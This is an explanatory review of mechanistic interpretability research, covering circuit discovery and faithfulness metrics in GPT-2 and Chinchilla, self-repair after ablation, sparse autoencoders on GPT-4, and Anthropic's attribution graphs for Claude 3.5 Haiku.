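A small circuit that does the task may not be the one the model uses. Drori tested this in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits, which looked easy to interpret. But the same search also found a circuit for the nonsense task of writing "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. That circuit needed only about 30 components to get more than 95 per cent right, compared with about 10 for the sensible task of choosing "he" or "she".

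Drori also used sentences such as "When Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". A circuit could choose "him" because Leo is male or because Mia is not, and both rules work when the names differ in gender. The full model also did well when the names had the same gender, so it could not have been relying on the second rule. Yet the search often returned a circuit that failed on every same-gender sentence. Some components also responded to different things in the isolated circuit than in the full model.

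As Drori points out, these results count against the search method more than against sparse training. Drori also switched off unused components instead of freezing them at their average, which made the circuits smaller but perhaps less faithful. But more generally, removing the rest of a network can change what the remaining parts do, so a circuit that works alone is only weak evidence about how the parts work together.

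Researchers may be able to start from even smaller pieces. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models. But one weight can belong to many circuits and do something different in each, so researchers would still have to combine these explanations.

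### Tiny networks that resist explanation

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, has been exploring how to estimate what typically happens. In January 2026 it published *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, most of which nobody has fully explained. ARC's test is whether someone can work out a network's accuracy from its structure, without running it on examples, at least as efficiently as by trying random inputs.

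One family of these networks takes a list of numbers and outputs the position of the second largest. For a network with 10 parameters and lists of two numbers, ARC calculated from the weights that it should make about one mistake in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. ARC also more or less understands a network with 32 parameters for lists of three, and used its analysis to build an improved version by hand, raising accuracy from 98.5 to 99.99 per cent.

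The next network ARC studied closely has 432 parameters and handles lists of ten numbers. ARC identified what several of its 16 neurons do. One, for example, tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent number. ARC used this idea to build a different network by hand that is right 99 per cent of the time, compared with 95.3 per cent for the trained one. But ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to the handmade ones, and most of the neurons it had not explained were densely connected. Its descriptions were also approximate, and the errors mattered more as it moved on to more complicated neurons. ARC does not count this as a full explanation, because it could not use what it knew to estimate the network's accuracy well.

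Size alone does not explain the difficulty. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied has more than 200,000 weights, around 500 times as many as this one. It was easier to reverse-engineer partly because ARC sets a stricter standard, and probably also because modular addition has unusually tidy mathematics, which allows one formula to describe hundreds of neurons. Some trained networks can be completely reconstructed, but success with one is weak evidence that the next can be, even if the next is far smaller.

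Language models can easily find the second-largest number in a list and do many other tasks. ARC therefore expects that fully explaining a network with a few hundred parameters will have to become fairly easy before anyone can fully explain one with billions.

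## Circuits in language models: removing and isolating parts

Nobody has fully explained a language model, so researchers usually choose one narrow behaviour and look for the circuit that produces it. The search typically goes like this:

1. They write pairs of prompts that differ only in what determines the answer.
2. They patch each component's activation in turn from one prompt's run into the other's, and record how much the output changes.
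3. They rank the components by these changes and keep the top ones as the proposed circuit.
4. They ablate everything outside the circuit and compare its output with the full model's.

A circuit's faithfulness is how closely its output matches the full model's. High faithfulness is weaker evidence than a successful reconstruction by replacement, because the circuit still uses the model's own heads and neurons. It suggests that researchers have found the right parts, but not that they have described them correctly.

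### A circuit for finishing a sentence

In the best-known example, *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. They gave it unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". The model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time.

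One way to do this task is to list the names, cross out the one that appears twice and output the other. Working backwards from the output, Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that do something similar. They sorted them into seven classes:

| Class of heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate token | Signal, at the second "John", where the first one was |
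| Induction | Send a similar signal, using what the previous token heads copied |
| S-inhibition | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers away from "John", the subject (S) |
| Name mover | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | Take over if the name movers stop working |

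To test the circuit, they replaced the output of every other head with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. The right name's average lead over the wrong one fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit recovered

$$\frac{3.10}{3.56} \approx 87\%$$

of the model's performance.

The circuit also helped Wang and colleagues predict a mistake. If the model relies on detecting which name appears twice, a second mention of Mary should cause errors. When they inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. An extra mention of John did not raise the error rate. This is a small case of reconstruction by derivation, though they accept that someone could have found such examples without the circuit.

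They also reported several gaps in their explanation. They did not study the blocks of neurons, although removing all the blocks after the first layer destroyed the ability. They could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do. When they searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, they found differences of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original lead. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's lead, closer than the 26-head circuit, although the simpler circuit was easier to show to be incomplete.

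### What the 87 per cent depends on

Researchers still use this circuit, mostly to test new methods. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested it using several reasonable variations on the original test. They ablated connections instead of whole heads, used activations from another prompt instead of averages, or ablated heads at every word instead of selected ones. Some scores were above 100 per cent, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did, and others were below zero, meaning it favoured the wrong name.

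The score even depends on whether we average before or after dividing the circuit's result by the full model's. Suppose the right name leads by 4 in one sentence and 1 in another when the full model runs, and by 3 and 2 when only the circuit runs. The average lead is 2.5 in both cases, so the circuit scores 100 per cent. But if we score each sentence separately, we get 75 and 200 per cent, which average 137.5 per cent. Scores for individual sentences also varied widely, so a good average can hide many poor matches.

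Miller and colleagues conclude that the method of ablation partly defines the task. Replacing activations with their average over similar sentences preserves the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit only has to account for which name the model outputs. Setting activations to zero removes that information, so the circuit has to account for the model outputting a name at all. They also found that three automated search methods perfectly recovered the correct circuits in tiny transformers compiled from known programs, as long as "correct" was defined using the same kind of ablation as the search. Circuits can therefore be real and recoverable, but a faithfulness score means little without details of how it was measured.

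Small changes to the sentences also affect faithfulness. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), an automated method found circuits for the same task that used only 5 per cent of GPT-2's connections. Their faithfulness ranged from −0.85 to 0.42 as the order of the names, the number of people and the setting varied.

### A larger model with different labels

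*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) tested these methods on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many as GPT-2 small. The researchers gave Chinchilla multiple-choice questions and studied how it gets from the text of the right answer to the matching letter, A, B, C or D. They did not try to explain how it identifies the right answer.

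Of the model's 5,200 attention heads and blocks of neurons, 45 accounted for 80 per cent of the direct effect in favour of the correct letter. Copying the activations of all 45 from one question into another recovered most of the model's performance on the first question.

Describing the parts was harder. The team focused on "correct letter" heads, which attend to the label of the right answer and copy it to the output. They suspected that these heads pick out an answer by its place in the list, such as "second item", and found they could compress the information the heads use for this to three dimensions. The compressed heads worked as well as the originals on ordinary questions, and changing the punctuation between answers made little difference.

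But when the labels were random letters, like O, E, B and P, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the performance. So the heads represented more than position in a list, including something specific to the letters A to D. With the labels 1 to 4, the heads seemed to contribute nothing, but this is weaker evidence against the explanation because Chinchilla did badly on those questions. Lieberum and colleagues wanted to describe the heads well enough to predict their behaviour on unfamiliar prompts, and they only partly succeeded.

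### Networks that survive losing a layer

Zou and colleagues cite both circuits as successes of the bottom-up approach, but they doubt that circuits can fully explain networks, "even in principle". They point to evidence that networks work by iterative refinement, in which each layer slightly improves a shared running result.

Part of this evidence comes from image-recognition networks in which, as in a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running sum. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit and colleagues (2016) found that removing entire layers did surprisingly little harm to these networks. The additive design helps explain this, because information can pass through each layer or skip it. Three layers therefore provide eight routes from input to output, and removing one layer leaves four of them intact. Veit and colleagues also found that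 the most important routes are short and that layers often do not depend on one another.

Language models also compensate for damage. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla-type model as it recalled facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. The researchers measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how much that score changes when researchers ablate the layer and let the rest of the model respond.

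The total effect was usually smaller, although we would expect it to be at least as large, because ablating a layer can also disrupt the layers after it. When the team ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often increased its contribution. Late blocks of neurons, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score.

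Wang and colleagues guessed that GPT-2's backup heads came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. But McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in a model that DeepMind had trained without dropout. They suggest that training might sometimes break components by accident and so favour networks that still work without them, but they call this conjecture.

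### Why compensation confounds ablation

Suppose an attention head adds 0.5 to the score of the right word, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2 because later components compensate for the other 0.3. A researcher who measured the head's contribution by removing it would underestimate that contribution by more than half. If later components compensated for the whole loss, the head would seem to do nothing.

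Philosophers of causation have a standard example of this problem. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so removing her throw doesn't change the outcome even though her throw was the cause.

GPT-2's name circuit has the same structure. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers, the correct name's lead over the other name fell by only 5 per cent. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, found that a standard removal score is 0.74 for the backups and 0.14 for the name movers, so a search that relies on this score would rank the backups above the parts the model normally uses.

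### Repair as something to explain

Compensation counts against an account in which each behaviour depends on a single chain of indispensable parts, but a circuit can include spare parts. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model with two identical circuits that succeeds if either one works. Removing one doesn't change the model's behaviour, but we can still describe the model completely as two circuits, either of which is enough. Wang and colleagues also found GPT-2's backup heads with the same tracing method they used for the rest of the circuit.

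Later work has made such backups easier to find. Vaidyanathan and colleagues hold some later components at their normal values while they change an earlier one, so that the later ones cannot compensate. The name movers then score 1.16 and the backups 0.60. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) instead removes the name movers first and looks for heads whose importance then rises. This method ranked a known backup above another head about 94 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for removing heads one at a time. However, a researcher who does not already know the main heads must still search through combinations of heads.

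It is less clear whether repair follows simple rules. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads from several models as they processed ordinary text. Repair was common but incomplete, and it varied greatly from one word to the next. Perhaps 30 per cent of it came from a routine step that divides the residual stream by its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so this step magnifies what is left. Small groups of neurons that normally cancel earlier outputs also contributed, but the groups differed between prompts. Rushing and Nanda doubted that a single mechanism could explain all the repair.

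Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that one can. They studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of only removing this signal, the researchers varied its strength, $\lambda$, from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (reversed). They found that a later component's contribution to the verdict roughly follows a straight line:

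$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is what component $r$ contributes without the signal, and $\gamma_r$ is how strongly it responds to the signal. If $\text{own}_r$ is 1 and $\gamma_r$ is −3, the component normally contributes −2, which works against the verdict, but it contributes 1 when the signal is absent. The component follows the same rule in both cases, even though the change looks like compensation for the missing signal.

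Of the 81 components tested, 68 responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of those worked against it. Lines fitted to the responses at three signal strengths also gave fairly good predictions of the responses at strengths in between. Ahmad and colleagues chose the components for their links to words about truth and falsity, so other kinds of repair may work differently. Here, though, repair is a measurable relationship between parts that exists before anyone damages the model.

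Something similar happens in undamaged runs. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. When they changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer adjusted its correction. This is compatible with iterative refinement, but it is also an interaction between identifiable parts. However, a researcher who reads one layer's output may be describing something that the next layer will cancel.

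The claim that circuits fail "even in principle" therefore goes further than the evidence. But compensation does make explanations longer and studies of one part at a time unreliable, which supports the more modest worry about whether such studies can be combined.

### What newer benchmarks measure

*MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, 2025) compares circuit-finding methods on the same tasks. It found clear differences between them and presents these as evidence of real progress. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a competition based on MIB, combining several methods worked particularly well, as did filtering out components with unstable effects.

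High faithfulness scores are now common enough to serve as a routine threshold. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, uses the smallest circuit that reaches 85 per cent, in models with up to 4 billion parameters. But several recent papers question what such scores establish:

- *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) shows that faithfulness can favour the worse of two circuits, even when both are the same size and come from the same search method.
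- *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) finds alternative groups of neurons in pretrained language models, where Méloux and colleagues had found competing explanations only in very small networks. Alternatives were common when the model was unsure of its answer and rarer when it was confident.
- *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) finds that defensible choices of analysis lead to different circuits, and that these circuits are not interchangeable in what they do.
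- *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) asks whether circuits reproduce a model's mistakes. GPT-2 small made 640 errors on 60,000 sentences of the Mary and John type, so a circuit that always chose the right name would agree with it 99 per cent of the time without reproducing a single error.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues add two measures to faithfulness. One is how much the model's performance drops when the circuit is removed. The other subtracts the damage that removal does to unrelated tasks, because a circuit made of parts used for every task explains little about any one of them. Their search method, which scores sets of heads together, did better than the usual methods on both measures. They tested it on five tasks in three models, the largest with 8 billion parameters.

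### Arithmetic from many partial rules

The circuits for names and answer letters have a few dozen parts. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found one with thousands. They studied how Meta's Llama3-8B and three other language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads bring the numbers and the minus sign to the end of the prompt, where neurons in the second half of the network produce the answer. The circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96. For each arithmetic operation, 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough to keep it high.

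Most of these neurons follow a loose rule. One responds to subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number. The rules can do the calculation only in combination. Suppose one rule raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, another those ending in 8, and a third those that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 7. Only 158, the right answer, is raised by all three.

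Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of the 3,200 neurons for each operation to at least one type of rule. Removing all the neurons for one type of rule lowered accuracy on the calculations that rule applied to from 95 per cent to an average of 66 per cent, and did less harm to other calculations. They also worked out which rules should apply to a given calculation and removed the matching neurons. This did far more damage than removing the same number of neurons with other rules.

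Whether this explanation counts as understanding depends on what it is for. The general idea fits in a paragraph, so it goes some way towards reconstruction by comprehension, although nobody could keep all 3,200 rules in mind. The list is much worse at predicting mistakes. More rules applied to the calculations the model got wrong than to those it got right, although Nikankin and colleagues had expected it to fail when too few applied. The combined push towards the right answer was only slightly weaker in the failures. They tested the model's own neurons rather than substitutes that follow the written rules, so their experiments do not show whether those rules would be enough to do arithmetic.

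A long list of rules may also have a shorter description. The networks that add on a circle also combine many imprecise signals, yet a compact theory describes them. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) argues that language models have separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits of an answer, and reports this pattern in a wide range of models. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still presents loose rules and structured methods as competing accounts. If the digit-by-digit account is right, many of the 3,200 rules may be fragments of a more orderly procedure, which would be hard to see by classifying neurons one at a time.

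## Replacing activations with learned features

If neurons are fragments of something more orderly, researchers need better units. The main technical reply from mechanistic interpretability is to train a second network to find them, then check whether the model still works after its activations are replaced with reconstructions built from those units.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder learns a long list of features and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used this version at OpenAI:

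$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b))$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

Here $x$ is the activation and $b$ is a constant. The first equation, the encoder, gives every feature a score, keeps the $k$ highest and sets the rest to zero. The second, the decoder, multiplies each remaining score by that feature's direction and adds up the results to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$. After training, people label each feature by looking at the text that activates it.

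Suppose the activation is (3, 0.2), $b$ is zero, and the list includes "French" with direction (1, 0) and "law" with direction (0, 1). With $k = 1$, the autoencoder keeps only "French" and returns (3, 0), losing the small "law" component. With $k = 2$, it returns the activation exactly, but we then have two features to interpret.

Both extremes of this trade-off are useless. An autoencoder with a separate feature for every possible activation could reconstruct everything perfectly with $k = 1$, but the list of features would have no structure to learn from. At the other extreme, the network's own neurons also reconstruct everything perfectly, as interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq points out in his forum posts, *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*.

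Longer lists reduce the error without raising $k$, but they are hard to train. Without special measures, up to 90 per cent of the features in OpenAI's autoencoders stopped activating. The team reduced this to 7 per cent in its largest autoencoder, which had 16 million features. Larger language models also needed longer lists to reach the same error.

The error may never reach zero, however long the list. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to their GPT-4 results, and it worked much better with a constant term for error that adding features does not remove. With 32 active features, that term is about 20 per cent of the error from always guessing the average activation. This is an extrapolation, but it suggests that some of what the activations contain can't be described as a few items from a list. They mention unstructured noise and other kinds of structure as possible reasons.

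### Running GPT-4 on its features

Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the reconstructions from their largest autoencoder and ran the rest of the model. GPT-4's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's training compute. The same autoencoder scored 98.2 per cent on the measure most earlier papers used.

The two figures differ because they use different baselines. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token. A loss of 2 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 14 per cent, and a loss of 3 means about 5 per cent. The older measure compares the damage from the autoencoder with the damage from setting the whole activation to zero, which wrecks the model. One reply to Bushnaq imagines a model whose loss is 2 normally, 3 with the autoencoder and 13 with the activation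 set to zero. The autoencoder then recovers

$$\frac{13 - 3}{13 - 2} \approx 91\%$$

of the loss, although the model has become far worse.

Bushnaq argues for converting the loss into training compute, because each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last. A rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 undoes much more training than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, but the usual measures score the two the same. He guessed that replacing a single layer's activations with the output of most autoencoders of the time made a model perform like one trained with between 1 and 10 per cent of the original compute, or less, and studying circuits requires replacing several layers.

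One researcher who replied agreed that the problem was real but noted that the right curve for the conversion is hard to find. He also thought autoencoders could be useful despite the damage. Whether they can stand in for the model is a separate question, and Bushnaq's measure is more informative about it, since most of the 98.2 per cent reflects how destructive the baseline is. A model trained with a tenth of the compute would still predict most ordinary text well, so the 10 per cent figure does not mean that the features capture a tenth of what GPT-4 does. The damage presumably falls mainly on rarer and subtler abilities.

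*Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) reduces the damage by keeping the autoencoder fixed and training small corrections to the language model around it. According to a summary by IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, this takes 15 million tokens of text and changes at most 3 per cent of the model's parameters. But the features then explain the adjusted model, which differs slightly from the original. The paper still uses the GPT-4 result to illustrate the problem.

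*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* splits the leftover error in a 9-billion-parameter Google model into error from features missing from the list, linear error and nonlinear error. A longer list could supply the missing features, but the nonlinear error may need a different kind of explanation.

### From features to a replacement model

An autoencoder describes a model's state at one layer, but not how the model gets from one state to the next. Anthropic addressed this in two papers published together in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) sets out the method and tests it mainly on an 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight commercial model.

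The method uses transcoders. An autoencoder reproduces its own input, whereas a transcoder takes the input to a block of neurons and imitates the block's output. Its features therefore replace a step of computation. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the output of the neurons at that layer and all later ones:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell})$$

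$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ holds the feature activations, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ approximates the output of that layer's neurons. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training penalises both the approximation error and the number of active features.

The replacement model is the original model with the transcoder in place of every block of neurons. It keeps the original attention heads. With the research model's largest transcoder, which had 10 million features, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original got right with less than 80 per cent confidence, so very easy predictions did not raise the score.

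A match on half of such prompts is an achievement, given that every block of neurons has been removed, but it is still far from a working substitute. Small errors at one layer change the input to the next, where the transcoder makes further errors. For Haiku, Anthropic used 30 million features, with about 235 active on a typical token, and the reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent, compared with 11.5 per cent for the research model.

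### Building an attribution graph

Because the replacement model is often wrong, Ameisen and colleagues do not use it directly to explain a prompt. They build a version of it for that prompt alone:

1. They run the original model and record its attention patterns, meaning how much each head attends to each position. They then freeze these patterns.
2. They add an error term wherever the features fail to match the neurons. If the neurons output 10 and the features give 8, the error term is 2. The result matches the original model's output exactly.
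3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. With the attention frozen, this is a simple product, $A_{s \to t} = a_s w_{s \to t}$, where $a_s$ is the activation of the earlier feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to the later one. All the contributions to a feature add up to its total input.
4. They draw these contributions as a graph, which can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, and prune the ones with little influence on the answer. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the share of behaviour explained by about 20 per cent.
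5. They label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand into "supernodes".
6. They change the activations of these groups in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

The error terms guarantee the exact match in step 2, so the match is not evidence that the explanation is right. The share of the graph that depends on those terms is a better guide. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the research model completes with "telephone", features supplied 80 per cent of the input to the nodes that mattered, weighted by their importance. But only 61 per cent of the influence on the answer could be traced back to words in the prompt. The rest came from error terms, which nobody can interpret.

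### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues' introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Haiku gives "Austin" a 98 per cent probability. It could do this in two steps, by finding the state and then its capital, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

The graph contained several features for the word "capital" or the idea of a capital city, some of which also responded in Chinese, Turkish or Hindi, and the researchers grouped these together. A second group covered different aspects of Texas. A third pushed the model towards naming a capital, and a fourth towards saying "Austin". One feature in the fourth group was most active on text about landmarks in central Texas, but the researchers classified it by its effect on the output.

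They found these paths between the groups:

- The "Dallas" features, with some help from "state" features, activated the "Texas" features.
- The "capital" features activated the "say a capital" features.
- The "Texas" and "say a capital" features together raised the score of "Austin", both directly and through the "say Austin" features.
- A weaker shortcut led straight from "Dallas" to "say Austin".

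So the graph shows both reasoning in two steps and something closer to a memorised link.

The researchers then tested this in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features became inactive, while the "say a capital" features stayed at 88 per cent of their normal level. The model's top answers were now Albany and Sacramento, the capitals of other states.

A swap gives a sharper test. If the answer depends on an intermediate step for the state, changing that step should change the capital. The researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a matching group of "California" features. They returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports the result along with four similar swaps:

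| Features activated in place of "Texas" | Strength | Top answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

The word "Dallas" stayed in the prompt in every experiment, so these results are good evidence that the model uses a separate step for the place whose capital it names. But the interventions were strong, which is a reason for some caution. The researchers had to activate the features for places other than US states at eight times the normal level, which suggests these features fit less naturally into the circuit. They also pushed the "Texas" features well below zero. Ameisen and colleagues suspect such overcompensation is necessary because the features capture only part of the mechanism.

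Other groups have found the same two steps. A 2025 review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode reports both the path through Texas and the shortcut in the much weaker Gemma-2-2B.

A top-down researcher could object that this didn't require 30 million features, since anyone who suspected an intermediate step for the state could have looked for it with a probe. The advantage of a graph is clearer when the researchers' guess is wrong. Haiku followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues expected the model to choose the rhyme only when it reached the last word, but features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before the second line began. Suppressing the "rabbit" features at that point changed the second line to "His hunger was a powerful habit".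 The researchers found such features in only about half the poems they examined, so the model may not always plan ahead, or the transcoder may lack some of the necessary features.

### What a graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the published examples, which come from that quarter, capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

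Error terms cause some of the failures. Haiku refused a request for malware disguised with scrambled spelling and odd capitals, but nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, so the graph could not show why it refused. A transcoder trained on ordinary text is likely to do worst on such unusual inputs.

The graphs also omit inactive features. Haiku has features that make it decline to answer, and features for familiar people suppress them. To explain why the model makes something up, researchers need to know why the features for declining were inactive. Anthropic's team found this mechanism by comparing questions about Michael Jordan with questions about an invented "Michael Batkin".

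Freezing attention leaves out explanations of why the model attends to particular words. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph shows that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word. Ameisen and colleagues call this a kind of regression, since earlier methods had explained this in small models.

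Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled much of this gap four months later. A head decides how much to attend from one position to another by multiplying the activations at both positions with a table of weights. If each activation is a sum of features plus an error, the head's attention score is

$$\Big(\sum_i a_i v_i + \varepsilon_q\Big)^{\!\top} W_{QK} \Big(\sum_j a_j v_j + \varepsilon_k\Big)$$

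where $a_i$ and $v_i$ are the activation and direction of a feature at the position doing the attending, $a_j$ and $v_j$ are the same for the position it may attend to, and each $\varepsilon$ is an error. (The full expression also has constant terms.)

 Multiplying this out gives one term for each pair of features, so researchers can list the pairs that contributed most.

In the Aunt Sally example, some heads first marked "Sally" as a word that follows "Aunt". Others then attended to names, especially the name of an aunt or uncle. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from what the second set of heads could match, the model suggested generic names for aunts instead. They had to do this in 3 to 10 per cent of all heads, probably because other heads compensated. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, changing fewer than half as many heads was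 enough.

They also explained the model's answer to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. Features for "correct answer" were active on the option 1945, and certain heads attended to them. They began to explain how the model identifies the right answer, which Lieberum and colleagues had left out of their study of Chinchilla.

To keep errors from building up in this extension, the team went back to sparse autoencoders on the residual stream. As a result, contributions that pass through the neurons are no longer simple products and may hold only very close to the prompt studied. The method also does not automatically show why a head ignored other positions. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) offers another way to split attention scores into features and measures how much of each score remains unexplained.

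### Circuits that hold for more than one prompt

A graph covers one prompt because its attention patterns, error terms and active features all belong to that prompt. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare graphs to "execution traces", records of what a program did in one run. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. Ameisen and colleagues describe the long-term goal as "globally interpretable units connected by interpretable edges which are globally valid", and say that their graphs fall short of it.

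Transcoders do offer a possible route. The direct connection between two features, leaving attention aside, has a fixed strength that does not depend on the prompt:

$$V_{st} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{s,\ell},\; W_{\text{enc}}^{t} \Big\rangle$$

This measures how closely the output of feature $s$, summed over the layers between the two, matches the input that activates feature $t$. But millions of features share one residual stream, so nearly every pair has some connection, including pairs that are never active together. Many of the strongest connections therefore have no effect in practice. Giving more weight to pairs that are often active together makes the list of strongest connections more sensible, but it hides cases where one feature keeps another switched off.

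The approach worked best for addition. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features that were active on at least ten of them. Most connections among these features then made sense. For example, a feature for "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9" connected to features for sums ending in 5. A separate pathway estimated the rough size of the answer, and the two together gave the exact result. These features resemble the collection of partial rules that Nikankin and colleagues found, but their connections also show how the rules build on one another.

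Interventions on 36 + 59 mostly had the expected effects. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the ones place. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

Even here, the team mislabelled many features when it relied on examples of ordinary text. It noticed only because it could check every possible sum, and nobody can check every possible input for a feature such as "harmful request".

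The choice of features may also hide a simpler description. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues cite evidence that models represent numbers on a helix and add them using trigonometry, much like the small networks that add on a circle. The graphs show a table of special cases instead. Transcoders are trained to preserve information but not its shape, so they can "shatter" a smooth structure into many separate features. Someone who had only the graph might then conclude that the model has no compact method for adding.

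Outside arithmetic, newer papers find some agreement between prompts. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) reports that 64 per cent of early-layer features in Gemma-2-2B kept their role when the prompt named a different place or thing, while later features were more specialised. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces which features a probe's reading depends on. Across 100 prompts per concept, the graphs differed at the edges, but the most predictive features appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. The shared core was clearest for toxicity and sentiment and weaker for reasoning, where the circuit is more spread out. These results suggest that graphs from different prompts can be partly combined, but they don't yet provide a circuit that works for every prompt.

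### Other models and narrower questions

Researchers have also applied the method beyond text. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that process both images and text, though human experts still work out the final circuit. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies it to image generators, using graphs to choose which features to change to correct a model's tendency to give an object a particular colour. This worked more often than choosing features that were active together and destroyed fewer objects, but in one model it still destroyed a third of them.

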